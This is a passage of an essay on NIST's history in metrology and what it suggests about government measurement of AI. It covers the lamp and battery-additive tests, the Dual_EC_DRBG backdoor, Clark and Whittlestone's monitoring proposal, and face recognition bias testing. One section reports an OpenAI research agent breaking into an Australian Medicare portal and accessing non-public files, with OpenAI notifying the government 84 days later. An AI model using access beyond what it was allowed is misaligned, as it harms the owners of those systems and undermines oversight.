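# NIST and metrology as a model for institutions that measure and evaluate AI

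## The National Bureau of Standards and what a measurement laboratory does

The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) is the national measurement laboratory of the United States. It keeps the country's references for units such as the volt and the kilogram, and other laboratories check their instruments against them. Since 2023 several governments have set up bodies to test artificial intelligence (AI), and some advocates of this testing, including Jack Clark of the newsletter *Import AI*, take NIST as a precedent. Congress founded NIST in 1901 as the National Bureau of Standards, and it kept that name until 1988.

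### Why Congress founded the Bureau

In 1892 William Mason, who taught at the Rensselaer Polytechnic Institute, complained in *Science* about eight different "authoritative" values for the US gallon. Two came from the US Pharmacopoeia, three from chemistry textbooks, one from a handbook of weights and measures and two from Treasury reports. Mason settled on a ninth, which he had worked out himself. The two Treasury gallons, of 8.3389 and 8.3312 pounds, differed by less than a tenth of one percent, which mattered more to chemists than to shoppers. *Measures for Progress* (Cochrane 1966), the Bureau's official history, also gives examples of larger discrepancies. In Brooklyn in 1902, city surveyors recognized four different legal feet, and some strips of land escaped tax because, after two surveys in different feet, they did not legally exist.

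The electrical industry had agreed units, but the United States lacked a laboratory that could check most instruments against them. An international congress in Chicago adopted values for the ohm, the ampere, the volt and several other units in 1893, and the US Congress wrote them into law the next year. The small federal Office of Standard Weights and Measures could verify direct-current voltmeters, but according to NIST's *Founding the National Bureau of Standards (1901-10)*, a chapter of the same history, it had to send alternating-current instruments, condensers and light standards to Germany and England.

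Witnesses told Congress about the problems caused by the lack of recognized standards. Arthur Kennelly of Harvard said it led to frequent, expensive lawsuits in an industry with $200 million invested. Electric light companies had agreed among themselves to call a certain lamp 2,000 candlepower, but it gave 400 to 500 by British or German standards. Germany's national laboratory, the Physikalisch-Technische Reichsanstalt, used an American-made Weston meter for its own precision work but would not accept the maker's calibration of it.

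The Reichsanstalt, founded in 1887, was also the model for the Bureau. German makers of instruments and optical glass, with 13,600 workers in 760 firms, had tripled their exports in a decade and credited the laboratory with much of the growth. Cochrane takes this from an American physicist's account of 1900 and does not try to separate the laboratory's effect from other causes. Britain followed with its National Physical Laboratory in 1899. That year Lyman Gage, the Treasury Secretary, brought the physicist Samuel Stratton from Chicago to draft a bill for the Bureau. Congress passed it in March 1901, and Stratton directed the Bureau for its first 21 years.

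Railroads, steel makers and manufacturers of electrical apparatus, whose products the laboratory would later test, endorsed the bill alongside the scientific societies. The firms wanted a reference that a customer or a foreign buyer would accept, which no firm could supply for itself.

### From a national reference to a factory meter

Metrology, the science of measurement, has a few terms for what such a laboratory does, and the example of one factory voltmeter is enough to explain them.

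The volt is an agreed unit for expressing voltage. To use this unit, a national laboratory has to build something that produces a known voltage. Around 1900 the Office of Standard Weights and Measures used Clark cells, batteries with a very steady voltage. National laboratories now use Josephson junctions, superconducting devices that produce voltage in exact steps of *hf*/2*e* when microwaves of frequency *f* fall on them. Here *h* is the Planck constant and *e* is the charge of the electron, both of which the international system of units fixes by definition.

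Suppose, with invented figures that keep the arithmetic simple, that the factory's meter gets its accuracy in three steps:

1. The national laboratory compares a calibration company's 10-volt reference with its own and certifies the value to within 0.0001 volts.
2. The company uses that reference to set a portable source. This comparison adds an uncertainty of 0.003 volts, because the source drifts a little with temperature.
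3. A technician at the factory connects the source to the meter. The source supplies 10.000 volts and the meter shows 10.020. This comparison adds 0.004 volts.

Each step is a calibration: someone compares an instrument with a more accurate reference to learn its error. The meter's error is 0.020 volts. If the three uncertainties are independent, and each gives a range at 95 percent confidence, they combine as the square root of the sum of their squares:

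√(0.0001² + 0.003² + 0.004²) ≈ 0.005 volts

The technician can then record that the meter reads 0.020 volts high, give or take 0.005 volts, at 95 percent confidence. The 0.005 volts is the measurement uncertainty, which defines a range within which the true value probably lies. The meter's traceability is the unbroken chain of calibrations linking it to the national reference, with the uncertainty stated at each link. The national laboratory keeps its reference far more accurate than any factory needs so that the reference adds almost nothing to the total uncertainty.

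Traceability helps when two parties disagree. Suppose a customer's traceable meter, also good to 0.005 volts, differs from the factory's corrected reading by 0.03 volts. The uncertainty of the difference is only about 0.007 volts, so chance is a poor explanation. One of them has made a mistake, and they can go back up the chain of calibrations to find it.

A documentary standard, by contrast, is a written specification of how to make, test or manage a thing. For the meter, it might specify how long the technician lets it warm up, at which voltages to check it and how large an error the factory will tolerate. Vannevar Bush, the engineer who organized American military research in the Second World War, was wary of confusing the two kinds of standard in his foreword to Cochrane's history. He thought work on fundamental standards "can never go too far", but industrial standardization can, by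 fixing a product's design too early.

A reference can also be a material. From 1905 the Bureau ground iron into fine borings, analyzed it, certified its composition and sold samples to foundries. A foundry tested its own laboratory by having its chemist analyze the sample and compare the result with the certificate.

In AI, an evaluation is a test of what a system can do or how it behaves. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which people use to compare systems.

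### The light bulbs of 1904

The Bureau earned much of its early standing through work that its founding act did not mention. Federal offices bought about a million incandescent lamps a year, and the lamps burned out very quickly. In 1904 a purchasing agency sent a recent shipment to the Bureau for testing, and the Bureau rejected three-quarters of the bulbs. They were not uniform by the manufacturer's own standards and fell short of the simple specifications the government had suggested.

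As a result, other government buyers began sending goods to the Bureau for testing before accepting them. They sent cement for a congressional office building, paper and ink for the government printers, and a new elevator cable for the Washington Monument. The Bureau rejected 4 of 6 varnish samples and 14 of 24 paint samples that it tested for the Lighthouse Board. Between 1905 and 1910, the number of tests and calibrations a year rose from 16,500 to almost 50,000, and the government's share of them rose from 26 to 70 percent.

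Manufacturers reacted too. The Bureau did not publish results by brand, but they became known, and a firm that lost a government contract could lose private ones as well. Stratton reported that manufacturers came to the laboratory almost daily to learn how to measure or to obtain standards. In 1911 the physicist Henry Carhart pointed out that the government bought only about 1 percent of the country's lamps, but he believed the tests had raised the quality of all of them. Nobody seems to have measured whether they did, but the manufacturers' visits are consistent with his opinion.

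For many goods, including paper, twine, ink and lubricating oil, no standard test method existed, so the Bureau had to do research before it could test them. But the Bureau's success also brought routine work that crowded out research. Stratton warned Congress that a flood of routine tests would turn the Bureau into a "second-rate institution" because it would stop developing new methods of measurement.

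### Who measured and who enforced

The Bureau told a buyer what a supplier's goods were like, and the buyer could refuse them. The Bureau itself had no power to punish a bad supplier.

The states held the power to enforce standards in ordinary trade, but most made little use of it. At a conference the Bureau held in 1905, officials from seven states and the District of Columbia described laws that were "practically a dead letter", and several did not know where their state kept its standards. Two years later, the state delegates unanimously recommended giving the Bureau extra powers to make the state laws effective. According to NIST's history of the founding, the Bureau could not undertake enforcement and turned to publicity instead.

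The Bureau used a special grant of $10,000 to send inspectors to every state, where they tested scales, weights and measures in 3,220 stores. The errors they found consistently favored the storekeeper. Almost a hundred magazine articles followed within two years. New Jersey and then other states enacted the Bureau's model law, and one state after another sent in its old standards for verification. The states acted voluntarily, but the Bureau failed to persuade Congress to make its certification compulsory for all commercial weighing apparatus.

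The Bureau's testing was not fully separate from regulation. Other agencies relied on its tests to bring fraud cases, and a published finding could hurt a seller before any agency had ruled. At a hearing in 1953, Senator Homer Ferguson told the director, Allen Astin, that the Bureau could regulate "pretty well" through the Post Office. Astin, who had already nearly lost his job over the question, answered that the Bureau did not want to regulate and was "a fact finding organization".

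### The battery additive of 1953

Jess Ritchie's company in Oakland, California, sold AD-X2, a powder for reviving worn-out lead-acid batteries. The Bureau had tested battery additives since 1919 and had never found one that helped. Its chemists identified AD-X2 as a mixture of sodium and magnesium sulfates, more or less Glauber's salt and Epsom salt, and in January 1951 the Bureau published a circular that reported no benefit from such mixtures. *Testing Can Be Troublesome*, a chapter of official NIST history about the affair, says Ritchie's sales fell from $75,000 in the first quarter of that year to $40,000 in the last.

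Ritchie had many satisfied customers, and they were probably sincere. Slow recharging, with pauses for discharge, can revive a neglected battery without any powder. Ritchie's instructions called for the same procedure, so customers who had no battery recharged without the powder for comparison could not tell whether the powder had helped. The Bureau had to defend a finding that the powder had no effect, and Ritchie could always say that a different test would show one.

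In 1952 Astin tried to end the argument with a test that Ritchie would accept. The staff added AD-X2 to a random half of the batteries, and only Astin knew which. Ritchie had an observer present. Afterward a panel that included Ritchie's own people examined plates from five treated and five untreated batteries and could not tell them apart. Ritchie rejected the result because the Bureau had altered his rule about when to dilute the acid. In December the staff of the Senate's small business committee released tests from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), along with a commentary by Ritchie's consultant that claimed them as proof that AD-X2 worked, though the MIT group had drawn no conclusion about the product's commercial value. When the Bureau repeated the work, it could confirm only one of the eight reported effects, smaller bubbles during charging, and only in acid as weak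 as that of a nearly flat battery.

The Post Office began returning Ritchie's mail, stamped "Fraudulent", on February 24, 1953. Three days later it suspended the order at the request of Sinclair Weeks, Commerce Secretary in the new Eisenhower administration. On March 24 Weeks's assistant secretary asked Astin to resign. The following week Weeks told the Senate committee that the Bureau had not been objective enough because it ignored "the play of the market place". His department also took control of what the Bureau could publish. The National Bureau of Standards' *Report on Battery Additives* (1953), dated April 16, bears a notice that only the Department of Commerce may release it. Physics Today reported that Weeks and his associates had told the press they would have asked Astin to go even without the dispute. That is possible, since other officials lost their posts in the same months,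 but no director of the Bureau had lost his job in an earlier change of administration.

As many as 400 staff members threatened to leave, and the risk of departures was greatest in the guided missile divisions. Weeks wanted the National Academy of Sciences to review the battery work. The Academy's president, Detlev Bronk, refused unless Astin stayed on in the meantime, and Weeks agreed on April 17, a day before the resignation was due to take effect. Two weeks later, the council of the American Physical Society declared that a scientist must investigate "without shading his conclusions under political or other pressures", according to APS News' *This Month in Physics History* (2024). In August, Weeks reinstated Astin permanently on the unanimous advice of the Bureau's Visiting Committee, a group of outside scientists who review its work every year.

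The Academy's committee did not report until October 30, after the protest had already saved Astin. Physics Today's *Jeffries Committee Upholds NBS* (1953) reported that the committee found the Bureau's tests "excellent" and concluded that the data supported the Bureau's position that AD-X2 was "without merit".

The vindication did not lead to legal enforcement. The Post Office had already canceled its fraud order in August, citing conflicting testimony. The Federal Trade Commission dismissed its own complaint in 1956, after its hearing examiner found that users' testimony balanced the laboratory evidence. Nobody seems to have lifted the ban on distributing the Bureau's battery circulars, and the Bureau eventually stopped testing commercial products.

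Astin had no legal protection. The director served at the president's pleasure, inside the Commerce Department, which also houses the present US center for testing AI. But Astin had a result that outsiders could examine, from an experiment with controls and a hidden key, and the scientific community had enough leverage to insist that somebody examine it. This earned the trust only of people who understood what a control was for, and several senators never understood why the experiment should count for more than a fleet owner's repeat orders.

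### The random number generator

In 2013 NIST faced the opposite problem, a suspicion that it had trusted another agency too much. The suspicion concerned Special Publication 800-90A, a documentary standard that listed four approved methods for producing the random-looking numbers from which software makes encryption keys. One of them, Dual_EC_DRBG, came from the National Security Agency (NSA), the American signals intelligence service, which had written the standard with NIST.

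The method uses an elliptic curve, a set of points that one can add together and therefore multiply by whole numbers. The standard fixes two points, *P* and *Q*. Slightly simplified, the generator starts from a secret number *s* and does two things:

- It computes *sQ* and gives out most of the digits of that point's first coordinate. These are the "random" numbers.
- It computes *sP* and keeps that point's first coordinate as the next secret number.

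Suppose someone knows a number *d* for which *P* = *dQ*. From an output, that person can recover the point *sQ* by trying the possible values of the few missing digits. Multiplying by *d* gives *d*(*sQ*) = *s*(*dQ*) = *sP*, which is the generator's next secret, and with it the person can compute every later output. An outsider has no practical way to find *d* from *P* and *Q*, but whoever chose the points could have picked *d* first and used it to derive one point from the other.

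In *Dual EC DRBG and NIST Crypto Process Review*, an account of the failure, NIST cryptographer Kelsey (2015) notes that the points can also be chosen in a way that proves the chooser knows no such number. NIST's standards included a procedure for this, but apparently nobody ever used it. The two points lacked the traceability expected of a voltmeter, because a reader could not follow them back to a documented origin.

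Cryptographers noticed the possible back door and a slight statistical bias in the output while the standard was still being prepared. Computerworld's *Overreliance on the NSA led to weak crypto standard, NIST advisers find* dates the disregarded warnings to 2006. Kelsey's explanation is mostly mundane. NIST relied on the NSA for knowledge of elliptic curves that it lacked. The editing committee was insular, played down outside comments, and included a champion of the method, and the records were poor. The coauthors from the NSA appeared only in the acknowledgments, so readers could not easily tell how far the agency was involved.

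In September 2013 newspapers reported on documents from Edward Snowden, a former NSA contractor, that suggested the agency had deliberately weakened the method. Bernstein, Lange and Niederhagen (2015), in *Dual EC*, see the leaks as a sign of systematic subversion by the NSA, while Kelsey, writing from inside NIST, treats the back door as an allegation. NIST immediately advised against using the method. In April 2014 it announced that it had removed the method from the draft revision (NIST, 2014), and it published the final version without it in 2015.

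NIST said it removed the method because the public had no confidence in it, although new points generated by the verifiable procedure might have met the technical concern. Few products depended on the method, according to FCW's *Panel recommends NIST declare independence from NSA* (2014), because experts had distrusted it for years. The greater harm was to NIST's reputation for neutrality, and that damage could extend to standards that had nothing wrong with them.

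Comparing the Dual_EC_DRBG case with the battery affair shows how much in-house expertise matters. By 1953 the Bureau had been researching batteries for more than thirty years and could repeat MIT's experiments within weeks. With Dual_EC_DRBG, NIST depended on the NSA for the knowledge it needed to judge the NSA's proposal, and outsiders who had that knowledge could not get NIST to act. *NIST Cryptographic Standards and Guidelines Development Process* (2014), a report by NIST's Visiting Committee on Advanced Technology, therefore recommended hiring more cryptographers, developing standards in the open and, where appropriate, holding public competitions. The committee wrote that NIST could still ask the NSA for advice but had to be able "to assess it and reject it when warranted". Kelsey doubted that better procedures would be enough to prevent a repeat. He expected more from independent expertise,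 a change of culture inside NIST, and an acceptance that well-funded attackers now try to weaken the standards themselves.

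## Jack Clark and Jess Whittlestone's case for government measurement of AI

Governments rely on AI companies for expertise in AI, much as NIST relied on the NSA for expertise in cryptography. Jack Clark worked at OpenAI before co-founding its rival Anthropic in 2021. In *Written Testimony of Jack Clark* (2024), he told a committee of the US House of Representatives that the clearest way to learn how to train and evaluate the largest AI systems was to work in the private sector, and that government and universities often lost talent as a result. Jess Whittlestone, then at Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, and Clark had argued in an August 2021 proposal, *Why and How Governments Should Monitor AI Development*, that governments need their own staff and tools for measuring AI.

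### The argument of 2021

Whittlestone and Clark observe that AI keeps taking governments by surprise. Companies deployed face recognition quickly, and governments had to work out a policy afterward. Much the same happened with deepfakes (videos faked or altered with AI) and with the recommendation systems of sites such as YouTube. Whittlestone and Clark attribute much of the trouble to poor information. Governments use inflation figures to manage the economy and traffic counts to plan roads, but for AI they mostly convene experts when a problem comes up, which is slow and depends on somebody noticing the problem.

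Clark and Whittlestone also argue that usable figures already exist. Researchers publish much of their work openly and compare systems on shared benchmarks such as ImageNet, a large set of labeled photographs. Scaling laws, formulas fitted to past training runs, roughly predict how capable a system will be before anyone builds it. The technologies that troubled governments in 2021 had been in development for well over a decade, so a government that followed the benchmarks could have prepared for them.

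The second premise weakens the first a little. If the figures were public, governments lacked people to read them more than they lacked data. Face recognition is an awkward example for the same reason, because NIST had published tests of more than a hundred systems by 2019. But most of Whittlestone and Clark's reasons for doing the work inside government are about people. Officials who did the measuring would know what policymakers needed, could advise other departments, and would make the government less dependent on outsiders. Universities and firms could do some of the work, as long as the government set the objectives and kept the core datasets and tools. A footnote names Britain's National Physical Laboratory as an example of a body closely tied to government that could also develop these skills.

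Clark and Whittlestone define measurement as gathering information that reduces expected uncertainty about something. Monitoring is measurement repeated over time, so that a government notices changes. For example, if AI for attacking computer networks were improving much faster than AI for defending them, a government that monitored both could put more money into network defense.

A metrologist would find this definition of measurement very loose. A count of research papers on drones qualifies because it reduces a government's uncertainty, although nobody has calibrated it or stated its error. The definition lets the proposal cover a great deal, but it does not require the calibration and stated uncertainty that let two parties with voltmeters settle a disagreement.

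### What governments would monitor, and why

As part of this monitoring, Whittlestone and Clark wanted governments to keep testing systems already in use. Audits of face recognition for racial and gender bias had happened once or at intervals, but companies update their products all the time. Where no test existed, a government could create one, for instance by recording regional accents to find out which ones speech recognition handles badly.

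The rest would cover new capabilities, including those still in research. Governments could count papers by field, record scores on benchmarks, and estimate how much computing power and data went into each system. They could also combine measures. ImageNet has harder variants, one made of photographs that systems tend to misclassify and another of cartoons, sculptures and other renditions of the same objects. If scores on the original rose faster than on the variants, a government would learn that vision systems were improving at the standard test without becoming equally reliable elsewhere. Robotics would be harder to track, because conditions differ between laboratories and the robots break. Amazon ran an annual contest in picking items off shelves from 2015 to 2017 and then dropped it, apparently because progress had been slower than it hoped.

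Whittlestone and Clark list six uses for the results:

1. Checking that deployed systems comply with regulation, including after updates.
2. Ranking products by fairness or energy use, much as the Energy Star label does for appliances.
3. Agreeing on methods for assessing a system's impact, so that companies do not grade themselves.
4. Comparing the strength of countries' AI research and industry.
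5. Choosing which research to fund, such as a field with many papers and little progress.
6. Getting early warning of risks and opportunities, for instance by tracking who uses large amounts of computing power.

The first and third uses directly support regulation. The fourth and fifth would also appeal to a government that wanted a bigger AI industry and no new rules.

Under the proposal, governments would test what is commercially available, with no more access to a company's information than an ordinary customer has, a limit that became important later. The only exception Whittlestone and Clark mention is security, where companies and governments might share confidential information about emerging threats.

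They also warned that a government might pay for a measurement body that "doesn't quite connect to the right parts of government" and produces information that no policy decision needs. They therefore advised starting with small pilot projects, each addressing a specific policy problem for officials who wanted the answer. In one pilot, a government would find out whom AI datasets represent and pay for new data to fill the gaps. In others, it would hold contests to find weaknesses in widely used vision systems, keep a national record of harm caused by AI, or track who controls the talent, data and computing power. They gave no budget and left the design of the body to later talks with governments. About two weeks after the paper appeared, Clark (2021), in *Import AI 265*, asked readers who worked in government to get in touch.

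### How the proposal changed

Clark had already made parts of this case in Stanford HAI's *How Do Governments Track and Understand AI?* (2020), an interview with three creators of the AI Index, a yearly collection of statistics about the field. He compared AI to a car industry without standardized horsepower, where one company could claim 100,000 "foxpower" and another 700,000 "flypower", and a buyer could not compare them. He also warned against relying on a single score, because a face recognition system can do well on average and very badly on one group of people.

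A more serious difficulty was already visible in 2019, when Clark (2019) asked the language researcher Sam Bowman, in *Import AI 178*, about progress on the main language benchmarks. Bowman replied that researchers were solving hard tests about as fast as they could invent them, though nobody had solved language understanding "in any satisfying way". A government that monitored those scores would have seen rapid progress without learning what the systems still could not do. In a heading in the handbook chapter *Information Markets and AI Development*, Clark (2023) writes that benchmarks are becoming irrelevant at an increasing rate. The chapter also describes how AI researchers use benchmarks to regulate themselves informally, and recommends that governments build systems for monitoring AI publications.

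In April 2023, Anthropic turned the proposal into a funding request for NIST. Its memo to Congress, *Strengthening U.S. AI Innovation Through an Ambitious Investment in NIST* (2023), cited the 2021 paper and asked for 22 more posts and $15 million more for NIST's AI work than in fiscal year 2023. The new posts would have roughly doubled NIST's AI staff. NIST had requested about 11 of those posts and $5 million of the increase. By Anthropic's reading of the budget documents, which do not always separate AI from other programs, Congress had last met NIST's AI request in full for fiscal year 2020.

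With the money, NIST could build a voluntary testbed, modeled on its face recognition tests, where developers would check language models for risks before release. Anthropic also wanted NIST to catalog existing evaluations and study their scientific validity, including how much small technical choices change a score. This is closer to the Bureau's traditional work than counting papers, because it treats the test as an instrument that may be inaccurate.

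Congress was considering increases for NIST that year, though not for this plan specifically. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking AI Provisions in FY 2024 Appropriations Bills*, the Senate bill included $68 million more for NIST's measurement laboratories and research, and the House bill $15 million more. For fiscal year 2025, NIST requested $47.7 million for its AI work. The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, in its *Policy Recommendations*, was still urging the Congress that took office in January 2025 to grant that request.

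Clark soon went further than the memo. In July 2023, writing in a personal capacity while on paternity leave, he advised the new British body on its priorities in *What should the UK's £100 million Foundation Model Taskforce do?* (Clark, 2023). He wrote that its staff should above all be able to give the most advanced models any prompt they liked, through the companies' own interfaces or, where none existed, by running the models themselves. He imagined a government telling a company that it could release a model only if state experts could first test it for a particular misuse. Ordinary customers have no such access. Whittlestone gave feedback on the essay, so she at least knew of the change.

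The essay also gives a much gloomier account of the state of measurement. Clark compared evaluating AI to a scene in *The Simpsons* in which a man keeps stepping on rakes that hit him in the face. He wrote that in hundreds of conversations, policymakers had assumed that good tests already existed for things like fairness or biological misuse. The 2021 paper may have encouraged that assumption, since it listed tests of fairness among the field's "well-established metrics" and described them as measures in development only in a footnote.

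By 2025 Anthropic wanted the government to require testing before release for models that reached ASL-3, a risk level in the company's own safety policy, according to Peter Wildeford's summary in *Anthropic's submission to the White House's RFI on AI policy* (2025).

### Carbon dioxide and methane

Clark returned to the subject in *Import AI 446* in February 2026, recommending an essay by Jacob Steinhardt, a researcher at Transluce. In *Building Technology to Drive AI Governance*, Steinhardt (2026) argues that technically skilled people can do more for AI governance by building measurement tools and making oversight cheaper than by moving into policy work. Transluce itself builds tools for evaluating AI and was hiring at the time. Steinhardt draws his evidence from other fields, and Clark picked out two examples from climate policy.

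One example is the long record of atmospheric carbon dioxide, which gave climate policy its foundation. The other is methane, which oil and gas operations leaked in large amounts until infrared imaging made the leaks visible from space. Satellites can now attribute a leak to a particular operator. Steinhardt reports that operators repair major leaks within days of detection and that the European Union requires satellite-verified standards for fossil fuel imports.

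These examples support different conclusions. The carbon dioxide record showed everyone how large the problem was, but Steinhardt himself thinks cheap wind and solar power has probably done the most to reduce emissions. The methane images showed who was responsible, and a regulator and a large buyer could act on them. The Bureau's light bulb tests worked the same way.

AI's nearest equivalent of the carbon dioxide record may be the time horizon published by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI. The time horizon is the length of the tasks that AI agents can complete, measured by how long the tasks take people. Steinhardt reported that it had doubled about every seven months since 2019. It shows how fast the field is moving, but not whether any company has done something wrong. Steinhardt also concedes that carbon dioxide was an easier measure to choose, because scientists understood how emissions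 cause warming. Nobody has an equally clear account of which number to watch for AI.

American fuel economy rules are a third example, which Clark did not mention, and are closer to metrology. They became possible because regulators could test a car on a chassis dynamometer, a machine that simulates the resistance of the road, and get a result that others could repeat. The EU's AI Act and California's law SB 53 expect developers to run evaluations, but according to Steinhardt no comparable set of repeatable tests exists, and developers largely decide how to measure their own systems.

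### The three predictions

Whittlestone and Clark ended their paper with three predictions of what would happen "over the coming years" if governments did not adopt the proposal. The predictions are hard to test because none has a date or a threshold, and because governments began adopting parts of the proposal in 2023, whether or not they got the idea from the paper.

The easiest prediction to check is that governments would fall further behind companies in knowledge, that deployments would surprise policymakers unpleasantly, and that hurried, uninformed laws would follow. Australia had a surprise of roughly this kind in 2026. On June 18 an OpenAI agent researching the cost of public healthcare broke into a statistics portal of Medicare, the public health insurance system. *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal* (Coker, 2026) reports that it accessed public and non-public files.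 The harm seems to have been small. The portal exists to publish aggregate statistics, and both sides say there is no evidence that the agent reached patients' records, according to *OpenAI Model Accessed Medicare Portal, Notified Australia 84 Days Later* (Novaknown, 2026). OpenAI told the government on September 10. The prime minister, Anthony Albanese, said this had taken "way too long" (Kobie, 2026, *Australian prime minister says it took 'way too long'*).

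Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI agent, Medicare portal, and a late email* (2026) gives a timeline of the delay, drawing on the Guardian and TechCrunch. OpenAI says it did not notice the activity until mid-August, about eight weeks after the breach, when it was reviewing old training and evaluation runs. It emailed a public inbox at Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare, almost four weeks later. An official read the email the next day. The agency told the Australian Signals Directorate, which handles cybersecurity, on September 15 and first asked OpenAI for details on September 22.

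So the company did not know either for most of the 84 days, and the gap in knowledge that the paper describes lasted less than a third of that time. The monitoring proposed in 2021 would probably not have closed it. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Notified Services Australia Months After Medicare Portal Access* (2026) describes the agent as a research model, which a government testing only commercial products would not have tested. A legal duty to report such incidents quickly would have helped more. The 2021 pilot closest to such a duty is the national record of harms, and in the United States ARI was still proposing an incident reporting system four years later.

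During the twelve days between OpenAI's email and the agency's first questions, the government had the information, but it had not reached the people who could use it. This delay is a small example of the failure that Whittlestone and Clark had foreseen.

The breach does not show that bad laws followed. The AI Act and SB 53 are better evidence, if Steinhardt is right that their requirements are hard to enforce without standard tests. Lawmakers in the EU and California asked for measurements before anyone had agreed how to make them. This makes the laws imprecise, but it doesn't necessarily mean they were rushed.

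Clark and Whittlestone also predicted that private interests would fill the gap with measurement schemes that served narrow commercial ends. This was about half right. Others did fill much of the gap, and companies compete for places on public leaderboards and advertise the results. Anthropic also has its own teams for measuring dangerous capabilities and effects on society, which Clark says he helped build. But some of the best-known measurements come from METR and Epoch, research organizations whose figures on task length and computing power have no obvious commercial slant. Clark and Steinhardt worry more that such groups are small and have too few skilled people.

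The remaining prediction was that companies would exploit the lack of measurement to deploy technology that harms third parties, and that governments would lack the tools to respond. Harmful deployments are easy to find, but it is hard to show that a company exploited the lack of measurement. The nearest thing to evidence is a tweet by Clark (2022) claiming that a surprisingly large share of policy work at big technology companies consists of getting governments to look away from some area of progress. He called it a "spicy take" and gave no figures.

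### Whether measurement replaces regulation

That remark can also count against Clark's own proposal. A government that pays for measurement can appear to be acting on AI while companies carry on as before. When Anthropic published its memo, others were calling for a new federal regulator, binding international rules or a pause in development. Anthropic's *An AI Policy Tool for Today* (2023), the post that accompanied the memo, grants that these ideas have merit but proposes more money for NIST as something simpler and "shovel ready". A skeptic could take this as encouragement to fund NIST first and never take up the harder proposals.

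Anthropic answered in the same post that effective regulation requires measurement, because a regulator must be able to tell whether a system meets a safety threshold. It described evaluations as one part of a "portfolio approach" that also includes companies' internal controls, independent audits and legislation, and it said measurement was not a panacea.

This is a good answer for rules that contain a threshold, such as fuel economy standards, but a weaker one for rules that do not. A government can require companies to report incidents or keep records without any benchmark, and the Medicare case suggests that such duties may matter at least as much. Also, if evaluation is as difficult as Clark says, a government that waits for good measurements before it regulates could wait a long time. The Bureau's history gives some support to both sides. Its survey of shop scales helped persuade states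 to pass weights and measures laws, but its tests of AD-X2, though sound, did not persuade the Federal Trade Commission to act.

Clark has mixed views on regulation. In *GPT2 five years on*, a retrospective on OpenAI's 2019 language model, he says he prefers to advocate a few policies that would be good in any future, and he warns that governments rarely give back powers. Measurement fits this approach because it is useful whether or not AI turns out to be very dangerous. Someone who thinks the danger is near will find the approach too cautious. However, Anthropic's 2025 call for compulsory testing is evidence against the idea that the company wanted measurement in place of rules.

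The other objection is that Clark has a conflict of interest. He co-founded Anthropic, whose products the government would measure, and he admitted to VentureBeat, in *As AI risk grows, Anthropic calls for NIST funding boost*, that it was "a little weird" for such a company to make the proposal. He argued that without public money, industry alone would drive evaluation, because industry was paying for it. The conflict could still affect the proposal's details. Companies have reason to like a voluntary testbed, a limit on access to their internal information, and a market for certifying AI systems, which the Anthropic post lists among the benefits. But Clark later asked for deeper access and Anthropic asked for compulsory tests, both of which would burden Anthropic too.

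The Bureau of Standards had industry's backing but still rejected bad light bulbs, because it had its own instruments and people who knew how to use them. For the British taskforce, Clark recommended a staff of 15 to 20, most of them engineers and researchers. He expected officials without technical skills to either get "brainwashed" by people from industry or write papers too general to be useful.

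## Measuring face recognition and measuring language models

NIST tests face recognition much as the Bureau tested light bulbs. Suppliers submit their products, and government staff test them under conditions the government sets. Anthropic's 2023 memo to Congress proposed a similar testbed for language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots. Language models are much harder to test because people use them for almost anything that involves text, while a face recognition algorithm does one job.

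### The face recognition tests

For the Face Recognition Vendor Test, companies and a few universities send NIST their algorithms as compiled software, which NIST can run without seeing how it works. NIST runs them on photographs that it keeps from the developers. According to the trade magazine Machine Design, the 2018 round used 30.2 million pictures of 14.4 million people, including some pictures of twins and some of the same person several years apart. The magazine reported that the software had improved by a factor of 20 since 2014, a comparison that makes sense only if the task has stayed much the same.

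An algorithm turns each photograph into a list of numbers, compares two lists and produces a similarity score. If the score reaches a threshold, which the system's operator chooses, the system declares a match. It can make two kinds of error:

- A false match links photographs of two different people. If NIST compares 100,000 such pairs and the algorithm matches 10 of them, the false match rate is 0.01 percent.
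- A false non-match is a failure to link two photographs of the same person. If NIST compares 1,000 such pairs and the algorithm misses 20, the false non-match rate is 2 percent.

With these invented figures, a higher threshold might cut the false matches from 10 to 2 but raise the misses from 20 to 35. NIST reports both rates because either can look excellent alone. For example, an algorithm that never declared a match would have no false matches. Which error matters more depends on the use. When a phone fails to recognize its owner, the owner tries again, but a false match lets a stranger in. In a search for visa fraud, a false match can lead to a false accusation or a deportation.

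### Differences between groups

NIST's *Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT) Part 3* (Grother, Ngan and Hanaoka, 2019) examined whether these errors were equally common across different groups of people. NIST ran 189 algorithms from 99 developers on 18.27 million images of 8.49 million people. The images came from American mugshots, visa and immigration applications, and border crossings.

The false match rate often varied between groups by a factor of 10 to more than 100. At a factor of 100, a threshold that gives one group a false match rate of 0.01 percent gives another group 1 percent. In the immigration photographs, the rates were highest for people from West Africa, East Africa and East Asia, and lowest for Eastern Europeans. Women had two to five times as many false matches as men, and rates were also higher for children and the elderly.

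False non-match rates usually varied between groups by a factor of less than 3, and which groups had higher rates depended on the photographs. In mugshots, Black people had the lowest rate. At border crossings, where the photographs were worse, people born in Africa and the Caribbean generally had higher rates.

Grother and colleagues did not try to explain the differences, but a number of algorithms from China had low false match rates on East Asian faces, which suggests that the choice of training photographs matters. Large differences were also not inevitable, since NIST could detect no difference in false positives between groups for some database-search algorithms from several developers, including Idemia and NEC.

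*Gender Shades*, a 2018 audit by Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru, was the best-known earlier evidence of bias. It tested commercial programs that classify a face as male or female, and found that they did worst on darker-skinned women. Many people cited this as evidence about face recognition, although classifying one face is a different task from deciding whether two photographs show the same person. Grother and colleagues measured the equivalent effects in recognition and found large ones. The critics' general suspicion was therefore right, but the details differed. In mugshots, for example, American Indians had the highest false match rates. In 2023 NIST separated the two kinds of task by splitting its program into a Face Recognition Technology Evaluation and a Face Analysis Technology Evaluation, which covers tasks such as estimating a person's age.

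Grother and colleagues also criticize how other researchers measure bias. Most operators set one threshold for everybody, but most academic studies in effect adjust the threshold for each group until the false match rates are equal, and then compare only the false non-match rates. This hides the difference between groups in false match rates, which is larger than the difference in false non-match rates.

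### Why the task suits measurement

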